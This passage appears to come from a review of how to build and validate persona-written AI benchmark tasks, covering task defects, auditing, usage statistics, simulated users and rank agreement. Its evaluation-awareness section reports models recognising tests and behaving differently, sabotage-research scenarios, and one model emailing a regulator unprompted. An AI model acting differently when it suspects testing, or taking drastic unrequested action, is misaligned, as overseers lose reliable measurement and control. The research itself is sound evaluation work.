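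It matched in 366 of the 400 trials (91.5%). In apps, the weakest setting, only six of the ten attributes had at least four successes in both groups of five trials, compared with nine in each of the other settings.

This measures how well a model follows a description of a person. A simulated price-conscious shopper who mentions money in every message would pass easily, although a real one might just choose the cheaper item without comment. Li and colleagues report fit to the persona separately from resemblance to people, and say that human studies are still necessary before anyone applies the results to real populations.

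### Five kinds of unrealistic specification

Tasks can be unrealistic in different ways, and a check that catches one kind of problem may miss another. The example of missing information below comes from *LHAW* (2026), a method that deliberately removes information from long tasks.

| Problem | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files or context | "List top customers", with no definition of "top" | *LHAW* |
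| Contradictory requirements | Make the antibiotic last two weeks without changing any prescription, when current prescriptions will use it up in five days | Invented for this table |
| Invented facts | The invoice that the whistleblower creates as evidence | Xie and colleagues |
| Too many stated deliverables | A greeting program that the agent must build in several specified versions, running it after each change | Xie and colleagues |
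| Caricatured role | A retired teacher who apologises for not understanding computers and wants help emailing the grandchildren | Invented for this table |

Real people leave information out too, so a task with missing information isn't always defective. But a real sales manager knows what "top" means and can answer a question about it. If the benchmark gives the agent nobody to ask and accepts only a ranking by annual revenue, the agent has to guess. Some omissions are also harmless. *LHAW* ran agents on its altered tasks and selected 100 for its benchmark, 35 of which it classed as benign.

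A persona prompt gives the generator a role but no files, so missing materials are a particular risk. Similarly, when *NexForge* (2026) removed the scenario from its pipeline for generating agent training tasks, the tasks tended to start from scratch and came with fewer materials.

The persona for the greeting program mentors a student in "more advanced concepts". The program's final version asks for the user's name and prints a greeting. A person who wanted this program would ask only for that version, but the task also specifies two simpler greetings and a test with the name Alice. These extra requirements remain because AgentSynth merges short tasks and instructs its summariser to keep all the numbers and information from each one. *NexForge* also reports that a few tasks contained more work than the stated number of hours allowed. Its reviewers most often marked tasks down for misjudged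 difficulty.

Caricatures are hard to catch one task at a time. Some retired teachers do want help with email, so a rater should approve the example in the table. The problem appears only when most of the older personas in a set make the same kind of request. Rating how well tasks fit their personas would make the problem worse if tasks scored higher for using the most obvious features of a role.

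### What a failed attempt can reveal

Trying to carry out a task often reveals contradictions and missing files that are easy to overlook when reading it. Xie and colleagues tested this by having the same generator write long tasks in a single step. They kept only the tasks that their agent could carry out with a complete recorded solution, then tested a stronger agent, based on GPT-5.1, on those tasks.

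| How the generator wrote the task | Complete solution recorded | Stronger agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 5–10 actions | 64% | 60% |
| One step, 10–20 actions | 33% | 51% |
| One step, 20–30 actions | 11% | 48% |
| Step by step, level 1 (about 5 actions) | 65% | 62% |
| Step by step, level 3 (about 23 actions) | 57% | 20% |
| Step by step, level 6 (about 45 actions) | 52% | 14% |

The agent's own mistakes could account for most of its failures on the hard one-step tasks, so the 89% failure rate doesn't mean that 89% of those tasks were defective. If every task were possible, and the agent got each action right 93% of the time and never recovered from an error, it would finish about 58%, 34% and 16% of tasks in the middle of the three length ranges, close to the actual 64%, 33% and 11%. The generator may also write worse tasks when it aims for longer ones. We can't tell from the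 completion rates how much each explanation contributes.

The 52% also comes from an uneven comparison, because the pipeline in the step-by-step method can rewrite a short task to match what the agent managed to do, while the agent had to complete a one-step task as written.

Discarding every task that an agent fails removes difficult tasks along with impossible ones. The stronger agent did only slightly worse on the hard one-step tasks than on the easy ones, so the few hard tasks that remained were probably the easier ones.

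A builder therefore has to find out why each attempt failed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a failure to the task if the agent needed information that was not in the prompt, the files or standard knowledge of the field, and to the agent if it made an unrelated mistake or ran out of time because of an inefficient strategy. For example, the pharmacist's task is defective if the ward stock list has no quantities, but not if the agent confuses milligrams with grams.

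*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) used both reading and trial runs to check 731 coding tasks, which were not persona-written. One model read each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. Separately, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a judge attributed each failure to the agent or to the task. These trial runs flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first review had missed.

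The trial runs found problems that reading had missed, but they did not flag 146 of the tasks that reading had flagged. One likely reason is that some defects make a task easier. If the instructions give away part of the solution, agents succeed and there is no failure to investigate. The builders eventually repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%).

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) combined the two kinds of evidence by giving the auditing model programs that agents had written for each task. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, the share of known defects it found on one benchmark rose from 83.3% to 91.7%.

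### Starting from real files

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, argue that occupational tasks written directly by language models often look plausible but are detached from real work and very similar in style. They offer this as the reason for their method and don't measure it. Their pipeline uses occupations instead of personas and produces training data, but a benchmark builder could use the same steps:

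1. The pipeline takes one of 65 occupations from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, and searches the public web for files that someone in that occupation might use. It avoids files that earlier tasks have used.
2. A language model writes any extra files the scenario needs, then a work request and a list of scoring rules, 42 on average.
3. An agent that sees only the request and the files attempts the work.
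4. An evaluator scores the result rule by rule. The pipeline then assigns every rule without full marks to one or more causes: the agent, the task or the scoring rule itself. A request that refers to contents missing from the files is a task defect. A rule that demands more than the request implies is a rule defect.
5. The pipeline repairs defects in the request, the model-written files and the rules, but leaves the real files unchanged. It does nothing about failures caused only by the agent. Then the agent tries again.

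The pipeline accepts a task once no failure traces back to the task or the rules. If the same rule still causes problems after three rounds, the pipeline discards the task and starts again.

In the first versions, an average of 1.66 rules per task failed because of a defect in the rule, and 0.92 because of a defect in the task. Both averages fell to zero after three rounds, partly because the pipeline keeps only tasks in which it detects no remaining defects.

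A trial run can detect only defects that lead to a lost mark. One model, GLM-5.2, writes the scenarios, attempts them and runs the rest of the pipeline, so it may accept its own factual errors when it does the work. *Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk in a similar pipeline by using one company's model to write the tasks and another's to solve them.

Using real files also leaves gaps in coverage. Both pipelines depend on publicly available files, and ports and hospitals seldom publish berth schedules or ward stock lists. Pan and colleagues discard files longer than 50 pages or larger than 2 MB, which excludes many contracts and technical manuals.

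Zhu and colleagues also report that training on 20,000 of their tasks raised a model's success on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, from 13.4% to 25.2%. This is indirect evidence that the tasks resemble professional work. But the model trained on GLM-5.2's complete solutions, so it may have improved mainly by learning to imitate a stronger model.

### When a model recognises a test

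Unrealistic details can also make it easy for a model to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The 2026 evidence comes mostly from tests of safety and honesty, and none of the studies below tested persona-written work tasks.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models in the role of research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. Models may be recognizing tests more often, since Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 system card that this model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

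A model may recognize a test from either the task or its surroundings. For example, another model simulating the user and the software may invent suspiciously convenient tools or send obviously fake replies. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues took tasks from real coding sessions at their institute and ran them in their simulated environment. When models had to pick the test from two sessions, the best was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was fairly convincing. The sabotage scenarios, run in the same environment, still looked more like tests than the real sessions did, so the tasks themselves were raising suspicion.

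Models can also recognise a test by its format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 open-weight models classify conversations as tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. Several models seemed to be responding mainly to format. One model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 when the researchers varied format independently of purpose. Models may recognise a persona-written set just as easily if every task has a date range and a list of deliverables.

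Recognition matters most if it changes what models do. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made simulated safety tests more realistic by having a copy of the evaluated model criticise each simulated message and choose the most lifelike version. They then had the model compare each test with a real conversation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model ranked the test as more realistic.

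| Evaluated model | Before | After | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The direction of the effect differs between models partly because the events in the scenarios changed. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the original tests was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps after blatant wrongdoing, when there was no person to consult, and the more realistic versions didn't create that situation. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests but went along with harm inside routine work. The experiment shows that realism affects the results, but it can't isolate the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested.

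Nayan and colleagues kept the harmful requests the same and changed only the framing. On average, the models they tested complied with 18.0% of requests in the original framing. Compliance fell to 13.2% when they told the models that a grader would assess the response, which fits the idea that models behave better in tests. But compliance also fell, to 12.2%, when they told the models that the situation was real, so any mention of stakes may make these models more cautious.

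A more direct method is to leave the scenario unchanged and suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's results from this method. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, while results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic notes that suspicion of being tested may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would help in real use too. However, Ivanov, who built a highly realistic alignment benchmark, reports in a forum comment that making it less realistic did not change model behaviour.

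For most persona-written work tasks, whether the assistant recognises the task as made up probably matters less. An assistant that suspects the berth schedule is fake can still work out the cheapest unloading order. Recognition matters more when a task also tests judgement. The pharmacist's task does this by including patients' prescriptions. If the assistant shares them because it assumes the patients are fictional, the result doesn't show how it would treat real patients' records.

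## Records of real use compared with simulated requests

Records of real use can show kinds of request that the generator never writes, which raters and trial runs cannot show. OpenAI and Anthropic publish statistics on what people ask their models to do, and a builder can sort a generated set into the same categories and compare each category's share. None of these studies examined persona-written tasks, so any comparison with such tasks is an inference.

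### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. GPT-5-mini assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. They never read the messages. To test the classifier, they compared its labels with human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

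In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted Claude conversations by their main output, such as an explanation or a document.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Free, Plus and Pro plans | Chat and Cowork, an agent for longer tasks |
| Dates | May 2024 to June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| Categories | 24, in seven topics | More than 30 types of output |
| Largest shares | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24% | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |
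| Use outside work | 73% of messages in June 2025 | Personal use: about 35% of conversations on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends |

OpenAI now samples 100,000 messages a month, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three topics still led in the second quarter of 2026, with images and other media at 7.8%.

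These figures suggest where a persona-written set probably has gaps. Personas based on job titles will mostly produce work tasks, which make up about a quarter of consumer ChatGPT messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests are for editing, translating or otherwise reworking text that the user already has. To produce such a task, a generator would have to write a convincingly rough draft. Data analysis, which the port manager and the pharmacist both need, accounts for only 0.4% of messages. Language is another likely gap, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English.

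People's job titles may also be a poor guide to what they ask for. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to a survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other things, whereas a generator acting as a manager would probably write requests about management.

The pharmacist's long task also looks unusual. Work conversations that Anthropic matched to pharmacists' tasks used about one-twentieth as many tokens as those it matched to statistical assistants' tasks, so many of the pharmacy ones may be short questions. But Anthropic infers the occupation from the task, so it could count a pharmacist's spreadsheet work under another job.

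Chatterji and colleagues found that getting information, and making decisions and solving problems, were among the five most common work activities in nearly every occupation. Real requests from ports and hospitals therefore probably have a lot in common, so some similarity among persona-written tasks is reasonable. It is still a problem if the generated tasks share features that real requests don't, such as a shortage and a request for a memo.

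### Calculating the distance

To compare a generated set with real use, a builder runs one classifier over both and calculates the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Here p(c) is the share of generated tasks in category c, and q(c) is the share of real requests in that category. The result is the fraction of generated tasks that would have to change category for the two sets to match. OpenAI publishes its classifier prompts and the share of requests in each category, so builders can reuse its categories.

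Suppose an invented benchmark gives equal quotas to the five largest ChatGPT topics and to everything else combined.

| Topic | ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Equal quotas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 16.7% | 12.3 |
| Writing | 24% | 16.7% | 7.3 |
| Seeking information | 24% | 16.7% | 7.3 |
| Multimedia | 7% | 16.7% | 9.7 |
| Technical help | 5% | 16.7% | 11.7 |
| Everything else | 11% | 16.7% | 5.7 |

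The differences add up to 54 points, so the distance is 27%. With these six categories, 100 messages drawn at random from ChatGPT would be about 8% away from the true shares on average, so a distance of that size in a set of 100 tasks could be due to chance.

The distance also limits how much a wrong mix can distort a score. If a model averages 50 in its worst category and 80 in its best, a distance of 27% can shift its overall score by at most 0.27 × 30, or 8.1 points. This limit holds only if the tasks within each category are typical of real requests in that category.

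The calculation is harder for *DeepResearchEval*, which has 10% of its candidate tasks in each of ten domains. Its domains are subjects, while ChatGPT's categories mostly describe the kind of help a user wants, so only four domains roughly match a category.

| Domains | Share of candidates | Closest ChatGPT category | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 10% | Computer programming | 4.2% |
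| Education and jobs | 10% | Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% |
| Health; sports and fitness | 20% | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | At most 9.6% |
| The other six | 60% | No match | At least 76% |

The 9.6% is practical guidance minus tutoring and how-to advice, and it includes requests for creative ideas. These figures give a distance of at least 16%. Dividing the last row into separate categories could increase the distance but not reduce it. The transportation, politics, finance and business, history, industrial, and science and technology domains have no matching category. No domain matches editing, translation, fiction, images, recipes or small talk.

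Even the matched rows depend on labels that may be misleading. For example, a software development task that asks for a report on coding tools is not a programming request. The three tasks published in *DeepResearchEval* would probably be classified as writing or seeking information, since each requires a researched report. If the classifier put every task under those two topics, the distance would be at least 52%, because they make up only 48% of real messages. The distance between the same benchmark and ChatGPT use can therefore be either 16% or over 50%, depending on how a builder matches the categories. A benchmark for research agents also doesn't need to represent all ChatGPT use, so requests to research agents, like the ones *DRACO* starts from, would be a better comparison.

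Builders also have to decide whether to classify what the user wants or what the AI does. *Working with AI* (2025) gives the example of someone trying to print a document. The user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI's action is to train someone to use it. Sorting generated tasks by goal and real ones by action would create a difference unrelated to coverage.

### How simulated users behave

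Usage statistics show what people ask for but show little about how they ask. Two studies from May 2026 compare real and simulated users in conversation. In both, the simulated user starts with a goal, so neither study tests whether a model can think up the tasks that people bring.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested 24 simulators: 7 closed models, 15 open ones and 2 with special training in imitating users. Their method has five steps:

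1. Take 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, with a model's summary of what each user wanted.
2. Give each summary to the simulator and have it pursue that goal in conversation with an assistant.
3. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation. The description covers requests, responses to the assistant, background information and style, and labels what each message does under two standard schemes.
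4. Convert the descriptions into embeddings and sort them into 500 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
5. Compare how the real and simulated conversations are spread over the clusters.

For the last step, they mainly used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the real and simulated shares and M is their average, it is

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

This is zero when the shares match. For a baseline, they compared the real users with other real users who had similar goals.

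| Source of user behaviour | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mixed | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b mixed | 0.251 | 0.401 |

The best simulator's gap on coding was almost nine times the baseline, and every gap on writing was larger. UserLM-8b did best on writing among the single simulators, but its training data overlap with the test conversations.

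Mixing simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation helped only slightly. Gemini and GPT-5.4 together closed about 9% of the distance between Gemini's result and the real-user baseline on coding, and less than 2% on writing. But adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B increased the gap on coding from 0.297 to 0.346. A builder who splits task writing among several models should therefore check that they differ in useful ways.

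On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at reproducing users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It seldom reproduced users who are terse, businesslike or commanding, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that are rare among real users. In general, the simulators matched real users' requests and background information more closely than their style. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the tone of generated tasks than about their content.

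Mehri and colleagues also compared the conversations' text directly, without the behaviour descriptions. The gap between real and simulated users then looked small for every simulator, because both discussed the same things in similar words. A builder who compares the embeddings of generated tasks and real requests could be falsely reassured in the same way.

### Making simulated users less cooperative

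*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gives more detail on style. The table compares people in customer-service conversations with a default simulator and with one that received improved personas. The last two rows show the rates of polite and formal expressions.

| Feature | People | Default simulator | With personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 54.6 | 11.4 |
| Words in first message | 20 | 72 | 13 |
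| Politeness | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Formality | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

As in *Persona Generators*, a language model repeatedly improves a program that writes the personas. The first version of the program selects which of four behaviours (terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity) each persona has and turns the combination into instructions for the simulator, which then talks to an agent. Two scores are calculated from 19 features of the user's messages. One is a classifier's rating of how human each conversation seems, and the other measures how well the personas together cover the range of real users. The language model uses these scores and a critique of the best and worst conversations to edit the program.

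The successful programs wrote concrete instructions, such as to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer only one question at a time. A task writer could do the same, because an instruction about what to leave out affects a request more directly than a longer biography does.

The simulated users' overlap with real ones rose from 56% to 79%. Overlap is one minus the total variation distance, averaged over the 19 features. Because each feature is measured separately, simulated users could match real ones on brevity and on politeness without combining the two as real users do. However, human judges judged the simulated users to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator.

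The researchers then trained two versions of an agent, one only on conversations with default users and one on a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first version succeeded 29.5% of the time and the second 36.4%, while unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. If each version had about half the chats, the difference in success could easily be due to chance. These scores reflect what the agents learned from the personas, so they don't directly measure how much harder a test becomes when its users are less cooperative.

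Both studies suggest that a persona should change how a request is worded as well as its subject. The pharmacist's task is 44 words long and mentions everything the assistant will need. A real pharmacist might attach the stock list, type "inj antibiotic down 60% this wk, how long have we got", and think to ask about tablets only after seeing the answer. To include that second request, the benchmark needs a follow-up message or a simulated user.

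The right amount of detail in a simulated request also depends on the product. Anthropic found that, among sessions that produced a blog post or article, the median had 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A complete brief in one message is therefore more realistic in a test of a coding agent than of a chatbot.

### Should a benchmark copy present use?

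Sampling tasks in proportion to real use can underrepresent important ones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to research results. Dangerous requests can be even rarer, so a benchmark sampled this way may contain none.

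Use also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages and technical help from 12% to about 5%. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, and multimedia from 2% to 7%. A benchmark that exactly matched ChatGPT use in July 2024 would have differed from actual use by about 19% a year later, compared with 27% for the equal quotas above.

People who have not started using AI are missing from the records. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) says early adopters favour specific high-value uses such as coding, while later ones bring a much wider range of tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports that people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up. This is weaker evidence, because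 the number of different tasks a person has ever tried can never fall.

These are good reasons to depart from present use, but they justify only departures that the builder has chosen and can explain. Many departures in persona-written sets are unplanned. For example, a set may contain many comparisons between countries because the prompt encouraged them, even though nobody decided to give them extra weight.

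A builder can separate planned differences from unplanned ones by calculating how far the planned ones should move the tasks from the records. Suppose 10% of the tasks are about dangerous doses, which are very rare in the records, and the rest are meant to follow real use. The distance between the tasks and the records should then be about 10%. If it is 27%, at least 17 points come from something the builder did not plan. Reporting results on the dangerous-dose tasks separately would also stop a good average on ordinary requests from hiding a serious weakness.

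### What usage records leave out

Each provider's records describe its own customers. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic study that Chatterji and colleagues cite. The Claude figure excludes personal use, which explains some of the difference, but Chatterji and colleagues also attribute it to the two products having different users. Neither group of users resembles the workforce. For example, computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use but 4% of US jobs.

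The records don't cover all of a provider's products either. OpenAI's series excludes business accounts and Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that technical work is probably moving to coding agents, so a fall in its share of ChatGPT use doesn't mean people want less help with technical work.

For privacy, Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, people under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing messages for training. A pharmacist who handles patients' prescriptions might well have opted out, or have a business account. OpenAI also adds random noise to the published figures and combines rare work activities into an "other" category, which makes the data least informative about unusual tasks.

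Researchers outside AI companies can't easily fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions, and that public datasets skew towards casual use. WildChat is a public dataset, so this skew may also affect the comparison between real and simulated users.

People also tend to ask only for what they expect to work. Many respondents to Anthropic's survey said that AI lacks judgement and management, which may be one reason management tasks are so rare in Claude sessions. A builder cannot tell from usage records whether a task is missing because nobody needs it or because people have given up on it or never thought to try it. To find out, the builder has to ask port managers and pharmacists which parts of their work they have never brought to an AI, and why.

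## Comparisons with human-written tests: difficulty and model rankings

A generated test can differ from real use and still rank models correctly. Researchers check this by running the same models on a generated test and a human-written one, then comparing the scores and rankings. The main comparisons use reading and knowledge questions that a model wrote without personas, so they are only indirect evidence about persona-written work tasks.

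### Rank agreement

Suppose a human-written test ranks ten models from A (best) to J (worst). A generated test gives the same order, except that the top three come out as C, B, A. *Rank agreement* is how closely the two orders match. Spearman's correlation calculates it from d, the difference between a model's two ranks, and n, the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

A and C each move two places, so Σ d² is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/990, or 0.95. Kendall's correlation counts pairs of models instead:

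τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three of the 45 pairs are reversed, so τ = (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. Both measures are 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

For the three best models alone (A, B and C), both measures are −1, so someone who used the generated test to choose among them would pick the worst, despite the correlation of 0.95. Most of the agreement comes from the weaker models, which almost any test would rank lower.

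*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, but the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place had nearly equal scores. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

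In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern across more than 40 benchmarks, using results up to January 2024. Benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models chosen at random. Agreement also depended on the number of models compared, with τ between one pair of benchmarks ranging from about 0.65 to 0.99. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models and reporting agreement separately for closely ranked groups.

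A correlation also needs a baseline, because strong models tend to do well across tests. Epoch AI compared 17 established benchmarks with one another and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, or 0.79 for pairs in the same category. If a generated pharmacy test has a correlation of 0.73 with a human-written one, this may show only that both measure general ability.

Adding tasks can make two tests agree more closely on how they rank models. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables that contain text, includes a proof that disagreement between two tests shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate that depends on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. This can only happen if both tests would produce the same ranking given enough tasks, which may not be true if the generated test has a different mix of tasks from the human-written one.

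### Valid questions that were easier

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests based on Wikipedia passages. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as adding or comparing figures. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands negation, and it pairs each question with four versions of a passage. In one example, a fire destroys all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, only the car survives, so he can no longer use the guitar. Of the other two versions, one rewords the negation and the other removes it.

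The model wrote poor questions when given the instructions for the original human writers. Gill and colleagues therefore wrote new prompts, had the model write eight questions for each passage, and kept the first one that passed a set of model-run filters. One of the researchers checked at least 100 questions for each test against the original guidelines and judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

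Sixteen language researchers and doctoral students also compared generated items with human-written ones, and judged the generated items valid more often in four of six categories. The differences were at most four items per category, out of 31 or 32, but the generated items did not look worse. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely, while human writers interpreted the guidelines in different ways and sometimes added "extra flair".

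To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept generated items that one of them had judged valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score for word overlap with the reference answer.

| Evaluated model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
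| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Average | 74.1 | 80.9 | 60.7 | 81.6 |

Every model scored higher on the generated versions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The average score on the stricter CondaQA measure, which requires a correct answer for all four passages, rose only from 42% to 44%, and Llama's score fell from 51% to 36%.

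The gap on DROP is probably overstated. o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 70.9 on the larger set of human-written questions from which this sample came, far above their scores in the table. Compared with those scores, the generated version is easier by only about 7 points for o3-mini and 4 for Llama. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on the human-written sample look low, but say a bug is not the cause.

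Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated items may be easier because they contain systematic patterns or lack the creativity of human writing. As partial evidence, they note that the human-written CondaQA questions tended to be significantly longer. They leave open whether the prompts and filters that made the generated questions valid also made them easy. If so, a persona pipeline with strict filters could have the same problem, and its builder wouldn't see it in the pass rate.

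An easier test doesn't necessarily change the ranking. All five models rank in the same order on both versions of DROP. But on CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last to first and Llama from first to third, and the rank correlation between the two versions is ρ = −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

The CondaQA result is weak evidence of a true reversal, though. The scores on the human-written version are all consistent with a set of 116 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 4 points. Only 11 points separate the best model from the worst, compared with 24 points on the human-written DROP questions. The models' similar scores may explain much of the disagreement on CondaQA.

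### Changing the retrieval settings or the model

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer.

The comparison covered two public question sets based on Wikipedia and two sets of real users' questions about products and sales at Pega, a software company. Each set had about 100 human-written questions. GPT-4o wrote another 100 for each set from a sample of the documents, with no filtering.

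In the first experiment, four systems used the same language model but different retrieval settings. Three retrieved up to one, five or ten passages, and the fourth always retrieved the top ten, however poor the match. The systems ranked mostly alike on the human and generated questions. Averaged over the four sets, τ was 0.84 for a measure of word overlap with the reference answer and 0.67 for one of similarity in meaning. Four systems make only six pairs, so a single reversed pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. The comparison was also fairly easy, because systems that retrieved more passages usually did better on both kinds of question.

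In this experiment, the rankings from generated and human-written questions hardly agreed on one measure, context precision (average τ = 0.08), which checks whether the most relevant passages come first in the search results. GPT-4o wrote each question from one document, so the top passage was often enough to answer it. The human-written questions more often needed several passages, so the generated questions left a gap in coverage.

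In the second experiment, van Elburg and colleagues kept the retrieval settings the same and compared five language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, a 7-billion-parameter Llama and Claude 3 Haiku. This time the rankings often disagreed. Several values of τ were low and some were negative, meaning that more pairs of models were reversed than kept in the same order. Agreement was moderate or strong for a few combinations of question set and measure, but there was no general pattern. Five models are too few to estimate agreement precisely, and van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance.

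The first of their two explanations is that the human questions are vaguer. A typical generated question asks which award a named actor won at a particular film festival, while a human one asks how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer depends on the year. A vague question leaves more room for models to differ in what they include and how they phrase it. Changing the language model can alter a system's writing style a great deal, while changing the retrieval settings has little effect on it.

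The other explanation is that the test may have favoured GPT-4o's style, since GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and reference answers and was also one of the five models tested. Reducing this kind of bias may help, since Silencer, a method for doing so, improved agreement with human benchmarks. But biased reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them.

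### A favourable case

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports much better agreement. Its pipeline splits a document into sections and has a model list the topics in each. The model then writes one question per topic, with the answer and an explanation of why it is correct.

The pipeline was tested on 100 passages from each of 12 existing question sets. Thirteen models, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1, took both the generated and the human-written tests, and each also served as a generator. The models answered without seeing the passages, so the tests mainly measured what they already knew.

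| Generator | Rank correlation, multiple choice | Rank correlation, open-ended | Accuracy correlation, multiple choice | Accuracy correlation, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.923 | 0.676 | 0.823 | 0.783 |
| Five models combined | 0.907 | 0.610 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.885 | 0.852 | 0.733 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.797 | 0.434 | 0.578 | 0.507 |
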